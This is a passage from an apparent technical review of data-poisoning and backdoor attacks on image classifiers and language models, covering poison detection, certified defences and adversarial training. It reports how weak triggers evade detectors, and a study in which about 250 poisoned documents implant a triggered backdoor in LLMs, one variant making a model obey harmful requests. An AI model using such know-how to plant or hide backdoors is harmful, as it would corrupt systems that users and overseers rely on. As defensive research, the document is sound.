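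Across six attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, HARVEY detected an average of 99.7% of the poison images. The attacks' average success rate fell from almost 100% to 0.9%, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of an undefended network's. But only 66% of the images it removed were poison, so with 5,000 poison images it would discard about 2,600 clean ones. CIFAR-10 evidently has enough similar images that losing these barely affects accuracy.

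### Weak triggers reverse the order

Most of those tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, far above the 1% or less that is typical of targeted attacks. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests an earlier defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, at lower rates. This defence flags the 5% of training images with the lowest loss after ten epochs. Against a simple visible pattern on CIFAR-10, it found 95% of the poisoned images when they made up 5% of the training set, but only 2% of them when they made up 0.3%. At that lower rate, the attack still worked 99% of the time on an undefended network.

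Flagging 5% of the images at random would have found about 5% of the poison, so at the lower rate a low loss suggested, if anything, that an image was clean. The defence found none of the poison at either rate when the attack included extra samples that made the trigger harder to learn. Guo and colleagues explain that networks learn clean images first when the trigger is weak. The same early margin can therefore indicate poison in one attack and clean data in another, and a defender doesn't know which kind to expect.

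Two other papers report similar limits. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), what a network learns from weak triggers at a 1% poisoning rate is hard to distinguish from easily learned clean patterns. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that a detector based on low loss separates poisoned from clean samples when the whole network is trained, but that many clean samples have equally low losses when only the last few layers are trained.

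Guo and colleagues combine two checks, one for weak triggers and one for strong ones, and give the defender ten known clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, the checks found between 86% and 100% of the poison and wrongly flagged 2–3% of the clean images. When only 0.3% of the training set is poison, a 3% false alarm rate means flagging about 1,500 clean images to catch at most 150 poisoned ones.

### Margins of the whole model

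A defender who receives a finished model without its training data can still measure margins on clean images. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) trained more than 3,000 networks, about half of them with a hidden trigger in 15–20% of the training images. They estimated how far clean validation images lay from the decision boundary in each network. The table gives the average distances.

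| Dataset | Clean models | Trigger sends all classes to one | Trigger sends each class to a different one | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| FashionMNIST (images of clothes) | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

When the trigger sent every class to the same wrong class, clean images were closer to the boundary than in clean models on all three datasets. With the other relabelling schemes, they were farther away on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, though only barely for the mixture on FashionMNIST. Edraki and colleagues suggest that triggered samples can act like a regulariser and smooth the boundary. A wide average margin on clean images is therefore not evidence that a model is free of poison.

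The direction to the boundary was more informative than the distance. In poisoned models, the smallest changes that switched an image's class were more similar across images. A detector based on this pattern correctly classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 models, but only 61% of a separate collection of models trained to resist adversarial examples.

Another approach, used by the detector MMBD, is to search for an artificial input that maximises the output margin for each class, and raise an alarm if one class reaches a much higher value than the others. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that a clean class with very distinctive features can also reach an extreme margin. At low poisoning rates, the trigger's contribution may be too small to stand out.

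The improved detector uses ten clean images per class to identify the features that normally define the class, and penalises the search for using them. The remaining margin is then more likely to come from a trigger. On CIFAR-10, with a small patch on 0.1% of the training images that affected only one class, detection rose from 66% to 96%, and the share of clean models correctly cleared rose from 86% to 96%. Against two subtler triggers, the original version detected no attacks, while the improved one detected only 20% for one trigger and 36% for the other.

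### A trigger can look like any other feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that choosing a different measure would not solve the problem, because nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one of their examples, an attacker pastes hats onto photographs of cats without changing the labels. The photographs look plausible, yet a network trained on them becomes more likely to classify any animal in a hat as a cat. In another example, the training data is unaltered, but adding a tennis ball to a photograph of a fish can still make an ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball because of patterns in the training images.

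In both cases, the network has learned a real regularity in its training data, and a wide margin is the normal result. Every detection method therefore depends on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training sample with that feature raises the margins of other samples that have it, and they compare features that are equally common in the data. Their assumption is about how quickly margins change, not how wide they are.

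In seven of eight test settings, feature strength separated poison from clean images almost perfectly. It did not separate them as well in the eighth, where 5% of the training set was poison, because the margins of the poison images were already so wide that more poison no longer widened them. Training on smaller random subsets solved this problem.

In one attack, a network trained on the poisoned data classified only 20% of triggered test images correctly. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of the training set, a new network classified 85% of them correctly, matching its accuracy on clean images. But each setting required training 100,000 networks. Rare natural features can also be strong. They note that a few photographs of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a network's accuracy on that breed, so a detector of strong features may also flag genuine but unusual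 data.

Clean reference samples offer another way to tell the two apart. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a small set of them to reconstruct the features each training sample should have, then look for samples that deviate in a consistent way. On each dataset they tested, this method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples on average across attacks and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. It doesn't use loss or margin, but someone has to verify the reference samples first.

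## What can be proved about how much poisoning a prediction withstands?

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will withstand any poison samples up to a set number. Unlike a detection method, it requires no assumption about what the poison looks like. For deep networks of ordinary width, the main certificates come from training many models on different data and having them vote on the class. A larger vote lead for the winning class over the runner-up guarantees more resistance, but that lead may have little to do with distance to the decision boundary.

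### Half the lead

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains one network on each part, and has the networks vote. A fixed rule, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each image to a part. The rule must depend only on the image. If it depended on the image's position in the dataset, adding one image could move all the later ones into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each part and fix the random seeds.

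One added or removed sample then changes one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, and the lead shrinks by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the prediction withstands

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed samples. Here $t_{c'}$ is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$, and 0 if it would lose.

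Suppose 250 networks vote on a photograph, with 180 votes for plane, 40 for bird and the rest spread over other classes. After 70 poison samples, the vote could be 110 to 110. If ties go to plane, it still wins and the certificate is 70, but if ties go to bird, the certificate is 69. Altering an existing image counts as two changes because it can affect two parts of the training data, the one the image leaves and the one it joins. A certificate of 70 therefore covers only 35 altered images.

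The guarantee also applies when a defender has only the poisoned data. The defender can compute the lead on that data and conclude that, if it contains at most 70 added samples, training without them would have given the same prediction. A wide margin in a single network doesn't justify this conclusion, because the poison may have produced the margin.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each network trains on only a small part of it. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

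| Attacker may | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove images | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | – |
| Flip labels | 50 | 89% | 91% | 25 |
| | 250 | 86% | 90% | 124 |
| | 1,000 | 76% | 89% | 392 |

If the attacker can only flip labels, all the networks can share features learned from the unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be divided among them. This makes the networks far more accurate. With 50 or 250 parts, the median certificate is at or just below half the number of votes, which is the most that any vote can guarantee. The networks must therefore have voted almost unanimously on at least half of the images, so the certificates hardly distinguish between those images.

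The voting ensemble's median certificate covers nine added images, or 0.02% of the training set. Its true resistance could lie anywhere above that. Gradient matching with 500 altered images often fails against the most stable targets, but those attacks were tested on ordinary networks rather than the ensemble.

On MNIST, the median certificate was 509 added or removed images when 3,000 networks each trained on about 20 images. A single network was right 50% of the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time. A prediction can therefore have a large certificate even if many of the networks get it wrong, as long as their mistakes are spread over several classes.

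### Counting the flips each member withstands

Half the lead is a cautious figure because it assumes that one poison sample can change any network's vote to any class the attacker chooses, when some networks would need many. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (April 2026) presents a method called EnsembleCert that drops this assumption. For each member of the ensemble and each class, EnsembleCert finds how many labels an attacker must flip in that member's part of the training data to make it vote for that class. It then searches for the combination of changed votes that changes the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flipped labels.

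Suppose ten models, each trained on its own part of the data, vote 8 to 2 for plane over bird, with ties going to plane. An attacker has to change four votes to change the prediction. If one label flip could change a vote, the certificate is 3 flips, half the lead. If each of the eight models that chose plane changes its vote only after 21 flips in its own part, the attacker needs 84 flips, and the certificate rises to 83.

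The search is fast because it only has to find the least poisoning that would let some rival class overtake the current winner. If a third class ends up ahead of both, the prediction has changed anyway. This is a version of the knapsack problem in which the attacker chooses one vote for each model, and different votes require different amounts of poisoning.

On CIFAR-10, with the same base model, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 label flips and 1,000 parts gave 173, so the smaller ensemble withstood up to 26.5% more. With 1,000 parts, one flip was usually enough to change a member's vote, and counting flips no longer gave a better certificate than half the lead. Levine and Feizi's figure of 392 for 1,000 parts is higher than either, but it comes from a different base model and is a median over all test images instead of only the correctly classified ones.

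Whether fewer parts are better depends on the model. These results are for kernel regression with a strong penalty on large weights, where a model's output reflects how many training samples support it. With a very weak penalty, the certificates improved as the number of parts grew, presumably because each model was easy to change and only the number of votes offered protection. With support vector machines, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same over a wide range of numbers of parts.

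### Other ways to turn a lead into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the training data. In the label-flip version that Levine and Feizi describe, each label flips with a fixed probability, and the final prediction is the class predicted most often across all the noisy copies of the dataset. A few more flips by an attacker barely change how likely each noisy copy is, so they can barely change how often each class is predicted. The larger the top class's lead, the more flips the prediction is guaranteed to withstand. Training a network on every noisy copy would be impossible, but a formula gives the result for linear classifiers on fixed features. The median certificate for this method on CIFAR-10 was 175 flips.

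Bagging trains each model on a small random sample of the data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, note that bagging's certificate assumes the attacker controls the prediction of any model whose sample contains a poisoned example. Suppose each model trains on 100 random draws from 50,000 examples, and 80% of models predict plane and 10% bird. If 200 of the examples are poisoned, a model has a 33% chance of drawing at least one. At worst, the poison lowers plane's share to 47% and raises bird's to 43%, so plane still wins. The same reasoning guarantees the prediction for up to 214 poisoned examples. Since nobody can train a model on every possible sample, the shares are estimates, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

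Differentially private training limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. In its simplest form, adding or removing one sample changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, so $m$ samples change it by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. If repeated training runs predict plane with probability $p_1$ and the runner-up with probability $p_2$, plane stays ahead as long as

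$$m < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}$$

With probabilities of 80% and 10% and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prediction is guaranteed to withstand ten poison samples. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the same calculation doesn't guarantee that it withstands even one. The lead in this formula is close to prediction stability, since it compares training runs on identical data. Ordinary training doesn't limit a single sample's effect in this way, so the same stability there doesn't prove any resistance to poisoning.

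### Certificates from 2026

All these methods change how the model trains. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) certifies ordinary training by writing the attacker's options, every gradient step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, so it gives an upper limit on resistance. The solver also proves a limit on the damage any attack could do, and the answer is exact when the best attack found reaches that limit.

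So far these proofs work only on a very small scale, which is expected because the related problem for linear classifiers is NP-complete. The models had a single linear layer, and the datasets had between 80 and 320 training samples. On a dataset with 100 samples, the solver could prove which attack was best within an hour only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. The results also apply to only one random seed, so a different order of the training data would need a new proof.

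Dividing the training data works poorly for graph networks, which classify items partly by their links, because labels and links are too scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, call half the vote lead the "robust margin" and show how it collapses when the data are divided. Splitting a dataset of scientific papers in seven classes into 281 parts left about four labelled papers in each. Even with 80 parts, the ensemble was right about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single network trained on all the data.

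The remedy is to generate extra training data within each part. The method spreads the part's few labels to linked papers, trains a network on the result, adds that network's most confident predictions as further labels, and trains again. One flipped label can now spoil many of the generated ones, but they are all in the same part, so it still affects only one vote. The method improved the guarantees considerably on several datasets.

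For hidden triggers, the guarantee must also cover a test image that the attacker has altered. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), vote certificates already cover such images if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. One applies the certificate to the image with the trigger.

Rose and Oprea drop that condition by combining bagging with random noise on the training images and the test image. Their certificates account for both how many images the attacker may change and how much it may change each one. For distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, they certified correct predictions on more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training set poisoned. An older method that adds noise without bagging could certify nothing useful beyond 0.5%. The advantage over plain bagging disappears quickly if the attacker may make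 larger changes to each image, because the noise needed to hide those changes also hides the digit.

### Do vote leads track distance to the boundary?

The networks' votes should be split on an image near the decision boundary, since each network's boundary is in a slightly different place. Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*. They trained about 150 small networks on separate parts of a dataset, such as credit card records, and added random noise to the vote counts to protect privacy. For each sample, they measured how often the noise changed the winner.

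With two classes, noise of size $\sigma$ changes the winner with probability $1 - \Phi(L/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma))$, where $L$ is the vote lead and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 50, noise overturns a lead of 150 votes about 2% of the time and a lead of 50 votes about 24% of the time. How often the winner changes is therefore an indirect measure of the lead.

Tran and colleagues found a strong correlation between these changes and closeness to the boundary on all the datasets they analysed. But they calculated closeness from a single network's confidence, as

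$$s(x) = 1 - \sum_c p_c(x)^2$$

which is near 0 when one class has almost all the probability. Doubling all of a network's scores lowers $s$ without moving the boundary. The result shows that samples with a confident prediction from one network tend to win by a large vote. It leaves open whether measured distance would do as well, and the datasets were simple tables with small networks. For large image networks, where confidence is close to 100% for nearly everything, the correlation could be much weaker.

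### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Dividing the data into more parts gives more votes, but each network has less to learn from. The best division uses parts just large enough to learn the prediction. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no defence can do fundamentally better. If the best learning method needs $n$ clean samples to predict a target correctly with reasonable probability, then by their conjecture any defence can tolerate at most $N/n$ poison samples among $N$ training samples, up to a constant factor.

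A target that needs 500 samples could withstand about 100 poison samples in a training set of 50,000. Voting comes within a constant factor of that. If the training set is split into 100 parts of 500 samples and the predicted class leads by 60 votes, the prediction is certified against 30 poison samples.

The argument for the conjecture starts with two possible worlds that differ in only a small share $\delta$ of their samples but have different correct answers for the target.

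1. A learner has to work out which version its data come from. It needs about $1/\delta$ samples before it is likely to see one that tells the versions apart, so $n$ is at least of that order.
2. An attacker who changes about $\delta N$ of the $N$ samples can make data from one version look exactly like data from the other. No learner can then do well in both.
3. The attacker therefore needs about $N \times \delta$ changes, which is $N/n$ if $n$ is about $1/\delta$.

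Wang and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in several simple settings. In one, the inputs are all unrelated to each other, so a learner can only memorise them. If an input makes up 0.01% of the data, a learner needs about 10,000 samples to see it once. In a training set of 50,000 it appears about five times, and an attacker who replaces those five samples removes all the information the data held about it.

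Rare patterns are therefore easy to poison, whatever their margin. A network that has memorised five photographs of an unusual plane may classify a sixth with near-total confidence, but if nothing else in the data supports that label, a few poison samples can outweigh those five photographs. The small group in the example based on Long and Servedio's work was vulnerable for a similar reason.

Distance does matter in another of the proven cases, where each of $k$ classes forms a round Gaussian cluster. Let $d_1$ be the target's distance from the centre of its own class and $d_2$ its distance from the next nearest centre. The two are equal on the boundary, and for a target on the line between the centres, the distance to the boundary is half of $d_2 - d_1$. The poison needed to defeat every defence is at most of the order of $\Delta N/k$, where $\Delta$ grows with $d_2 - d_1$.

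| $d_2 - d_1$, in standard deviations | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 8 | over 99.9% |

(Wang and colleagues' own formula for $\Delta$ omits a factor of two from the lemma it relies on. The table follows the lemma.)

Near the boundary, doubling the distance almost doubles the limit. Beyond about four standard deviations, extra distance adds almost nothing, because the limit is already close to $N/k$, the number of training samples in one class, and distance makes no difference once an attacker can replace a whole class. This result is the clearest theoretical support for thinking that distance protects a target, but the limit is the most any defence could achieve, and an ordinary network may fall far short of it.

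If the conjecture holds, a method that learns from less data should allow stronger certificates. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the voting networks more varied, automatically altered copies of their training images. On CIFAR-10, the networks then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, and the ensemble tolerated about twice as much poison. On traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the tolerance more than tripled.

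Suya and colleagues object that the conjecture overestimates how much attacks can reduce overall accuracy, though the objection doesn't apply to targeted attacks. The conjecture treats each target separately, but the poison that changes one prediction may not affect another, and an attacker with a single budget cannot use the best poison set for every target at once.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

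Under the conjecture, if $n$ stays the same, the tolerable number of poison samples can grow with the training set. Language models seem to behave differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They mixed in some documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

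Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 such documents, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number needed was therefore between 100 and 250 at every size, though it could vary between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5.

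The same held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean examples made little difference.

This is consistent with the conjecture, which limits what the best possible defence can withstand. Ordinary training is a weaker defence, so it can fail with much less poison. Suppose someone split the training text into 1,000 parts, trained a model on each, and had the models vote on each next word. The 250 documents could affect at most 250 models, leaving the other 750 unaffected. But each model would have only a thousandth of the text and would probably be much worse.

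The finding also resembles the case of rare patterns. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides almost no examples of what should follow the trigger. If only such examples count, the clean evidence stays near zero as the training set grows, and a fixed amount of poison can outweigh it. However, in a related experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the attack. Souly and colleagues also mention that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would increase the effect of both poisoned and clean data.

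These experiments tested backdoor attacks and did not measure how strongly a clean model preferred normal text after the trigger. They show that the share of poisoned data can be a misleading measure of resistance when training sets differ greatly in size. But for a prediction with wide support in ordinary text, such as a well-known fact, the clean evidence grows with the training set, and the number of poison documents needed might grow too.

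### Certifying that a prediction is correct

A vote certificate proves that poison did not change a prediction, but the prediction may have been wrong even without the poison. For example, a model that labels everything "bird", regardless of its training data, withstands unlimited poison. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a robustly reliable learner, which gives each prediction with a level $\eta$. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has corrupted at most a share $\eta$ of the training data and the true rule is among the classifiers the learner considers.

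To find how much poisoning the prediction for a target withstands, the learner can add many copies of the target to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and each time find the lowest error any classifier can achieve on the original samples. Suppose the best classifier that labels the target a bird gets 4% of those samples wrong. The true rule makes no mistakes on clean samples, so if it labeled the target a bird, at least 4% of the samples would have to be corrupted. If the attacker corrupted less than that, "plane" must be the correct label.

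The 4% is a kind of margin, measured in training errors. It is the same collateral damage that protects a group in a linear model, but here it comes with a guarantee of correctness. An attacker can lower the level, perhaps until the learner has no confidence in its answer, but cannot make it give a wrong answer at a level that covers the attack. If even the best classifier makes some errors on clean data, the guarantee is weaker. The learner can then be wrong, but only where every low-error classifier is also wrong.

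The level is practical to compute for linear boundaries and well-behaved data, but it would usually be worthless for a large neural network. Such networks can fit even random labels, so some setting of the weights will fit every training sample and still classify the target as a bird. Because that classification requires no training errors, a test based on training errors alone cannot certify anything.

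## Does widening the margin make a network harder to poison?

A photograph that resembles many training images tends to get a wide margin, and those same images help keep the boundary in place when someone adds poisoned data. Margin and resistance could therefore be correlated even if the margin itself gave no protection. Testing whether it does requires widening the margin, changing as little else as possible, and poisoning the model again.

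Widening the output margin does not necessarily make a network harder to poison. Doubling all the scores of a trained network doubles every output margin, but changing a prediction takes the same amount of poison as before. Similarly, weakening the penalty in kernel regression raised a target's output without changing the number of label flips needed to change the prediction. A loss that only rewards larger scores is therefore unlikely to help by itself, since the network can produce them by growing its weights. Increasing the distance to the decision boundary is more likely to help.

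### Moving the clean data

Suya and colleagues' experiments on handwritten 1s and 7s come close to a controlled test. With 3% poison, replacing distant samples with copies of near ones raised the damage to as much as 8.1 percentage points. But the separation between the classes fell relative to both their spread (from 6.25 to 4.55) and the room for poison (from 0.23 to 0.12), so either change could be responsible.

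Their other experiment on these digits, which raised the limit on pixel values, helps to separate the effect of distance from that of the room for poison. Doubling the limit also lowers the ratio of separation to room to 0.12, but leaves the clean data unchanged. The damage was then only 3.6 points, compared with 8.1 points on the dataset crowded towards the boundary. Distance therefore seems to matter beyond its link with the room for poison.

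Part of that difference is almost automatic, however, because Suya and colleagues replaced samples in the test set as well as the training set, so the same shift of the boundary now crosses more test samples. The result supports the idea that targets near the boundary change class first. It is weaker evidence on whether distant training samples keep the boundary from moving, and Suya and colleagues do not claim causation.

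Suya and colleagues ran a cleaner test on artificial data. They drew 10,000 training samples, each with a single feature, from two bell-shaped distributions, one for each class. They changed only the spread of the classes and kept the averages, the number of samples and the range allowed for poisoned points fixed. Error after poisoning fell as the classes became narrower. The test does not completely isolate the effect of distance, because narrower classes also pack the samples more densely, and density also protects a classifier in Talwar's theorem.

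Deleting the Enron emails nearest the boundary also widened the gap, but it did not reduce the damage.

### Restricting the poison

Filtering the training data can reduce the damage from poisoning without widening any margin. Suya and colleagues tested a filter on the Enron dataset that discards samples too far from the average of their class. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filter, and from 3.2% to 28.8% with it. The separation between the classes stayed at 1.18 standard deviations, but the filter prevented the attacker from using extreme samples, so the separation rose from 1% to 11% of the range available for poison.

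The filter helped more with the digits 1 and 7. With 10% poison, it cut the damage from 7.7 to 1.0 points, but the error without poison rose from 1.2% to 2.4%. Again, the separation relative to the spread did not change, so a wider margin cannot explain the improvement.

Enron remained vulnerable even when the poison was restricted, as the filtered attack still added 25.6 points. Poisoning did far less damage on Dogfish even without a filter, although the attacker had more room there relative to the separation. This is probably because Dogfish's classes lie much farther apart relative to their spread.

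### Better features

A network can also move the classes apart by computing better features. Suya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and saved it at several stages of training. They froze the features from each stage, trained a linear classifier on them to tell trucks from ships, and poisoned that classifier. They also tried LeNet, a much smaller network. The attacker could give each feature any value within the range found in clean images.

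The poison did less damage to networks with better features. Separation relative to spread and separation relative to room each had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. The correlations were weaker in networks trained without trucks or ships, at −0.66 and −0.90 respectively.

Someone who retrains only the last layer can intervene by choosing a better pretrained network, but this changes many things at once. Among the ResNet-18 versions in the repeat test, the number of training epochs had a correlation of −0.99 with the damage, so it predicted the damage at least as well as either ratio did. Longer training may have widened the margins, packed similar images closer together, or both.

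The evidence is less clear when the whole network trains on the poisoned data. Suya and colleagues computed their ratios from the features of clean networks and compared them with published results for two attacks, each using 3% poison.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room | Damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Older | 4.58 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
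| CIFAR-10, small network | Older | 0.24 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| MNIST, small network | Newer | 4.58 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Newer | 6.36 | 0.24 | 13.7 |

Poisoning did less damage on the dataset with better-separated classes when the networks were similar, but more when they were different. Moving from the small network to ResNet-18 greatly increased the separation on CIFAR-10, but the two networks were tested against different attacks, so the table can't show whether the increase made CIFAR-10 harder to poison.

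### Adversarial training when every image is altered

Adversarial training widens the distance to the boundary directly. For each training image, it searches for the small change that raises the loss most, and then trains the network to give the changed image its original label:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i)$$

If this succeeds completely, no training image lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. In practice it succeeds only partly, and accuracy on ordinary images falls.

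*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng et al., 2021) proves that a wide margin around the training images protects against one kind of availability attack, in which the attacker alters the images slightly but leaves the labels correct. If no image moves by more than $\epsilon$, every clean image lies within $\epsilon$ of its altered version, so a classifier that is right everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the altered image is also right on the clean one. The error on clean data can therefore be no higher than the worst-case error within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned data.

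In the proof, margin has a causal role only for altered training samples, not for targets. The proof requires the defender's $\epsilon$ to be at least as large as the attacker's changes, and it doesn't cover wrong labels.

Tao and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

| Change to the training images | Standard training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
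|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Towards another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Further into their own class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Random noise within the same limit barely helped in most cases, so the network has to withstand the worst change within that limit, not just be exposed to altered images.

Editing training images to widen their margins can itself be an attack. In the third row, the attacker made each image easier for a clean network to classify, which widened the image's output margin, and accuracy still fell by a third.

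Tao and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to features that are useful but weak. Suppose the data have one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 10,000 weak ones that average +0.01 and −0.01, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses all of them and is right 92% of the time. If the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02 toward the other class, the weak features' averages in the two classes are swapped, and the best classifier for the altered data is right on only 50% of clean samples. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, and it is then right 84% of the time. The training widens the margin and also changes which features the classifier uses, as in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' experiments.

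### Adversarial training against targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker alters only a few images to change one prediction. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) attacked 20 targets with bullseye polytope, using a budget of 1% and retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-18.

| Training | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 92.0% |
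| Random noise | 90% | 90.5% |
| Adversarial, up to 8 brightness levels | 5% | 77.8% |
| Adversarial, up to 16 brightness levels | 5% | 59.0% |
| Simulated poisoning | 10% | 88.6% |

Adversarial training stopped 19 of the 20 attacks but lowered accuracy by at least 14 points. This fits the hypothesis that a target is safer when it is farther from the boundary, but adversarial training may instead work by restricting the poison, much as a filter does. Small changes to an image should change an adversarially trained network's features less, which would make it harder to give a frog image the features of a plane, however far the plane is from the boundary. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

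Simulated poisoning is Geiping and colleagues' own method. It adapts adversarial training to poisoning in four steps:

1. Split each batch of training images into pretend poison and pretend targets.
2. Alter the pretend poison so that training on it would push the current network to misclassify the pretend targets.
3. Train on both groups with their correct labels.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

When the network was trained from scratch, this defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0%, even though the attackers knew about it and prepared their poison on a network trained the same way. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

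The defended networks resisted poisoning better but were generally less confident about clean images, the reverse of what one would expect if high confidence itself protected a prediction. Geiping and colleagues found that poison images no longer gathered around the target in feature space. When some did end up near the target, the network gave them the target's correct class, treating them as mislabelled neighbours. They did not measure distance to the decision boundary, so the experiment doesn't show whether that changed too.

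Much of the protection was in the network's features. The attack succeeded only 20% of the time against a network that was trained with simulated poisoning and then had its last layer retrained in the ordinary way on poisoned data.

### Flipped labels

There is less reason to expect adversarial training to work against flipped labels, because the attacker does not change the images. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. They flipped the labels of samples far from a linear classifier's boundary and compared eight methods, including the four in the table. FLORAL, their own defence, is a support vector machine trained against label flips.

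| Labels flipped | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Support vector machine | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.6% | 87.1% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 64.7% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 76.8% |

Adversarial training helped noticeably at 15% and 20% but hardly at all at 10% and 25%. But this is a weak test of the effect of distance, because the training changed each feature by at most 0.03 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, which required little distance between the boundary and the samples.

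The support vector machine is a large-margin method, since the hinge loss penalises every sample whose output margin is too small. It beat the ordinary network at three of the five poisoning levels and was slightly worse at the other two. It also caps each sample's influence, which could explain its advantage even if the margin played no part.

FLORAL goes further by training the model not to depend too much on a few labels. In each round it finds the training samples with the largest weights in the current solution, flips the labels of a random half of them, and takes a training step on the result. Bal and colleagues show that the model's decision boundary is smoother but do not report how far samples lie from the boundary.

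On film reviews, the plain support vector machine provided most of the gain in accuracy on poisoned data. With 40% of the labels flipped, a fine-tuned language model was 77.2% accurate. A support vector machine trained on a fine-tuned model's features was 85.8% accurate, and FLORAL on the same features was 86.4%. All three reached 91.1% on clean data.

### The cost for hidden triggers

A larger distance to the boundary can also make a network easier to poison. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as they became more robust to adversarial examples. The meta-review that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper suggests, more narrowly, that robust networks rely on different features and so are more likely to learn a trigger that appears consistently with one class. Adversarial training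 leaves a conspicuous patch as one of the few reliable clues, because a small change to an image can't imitate it.

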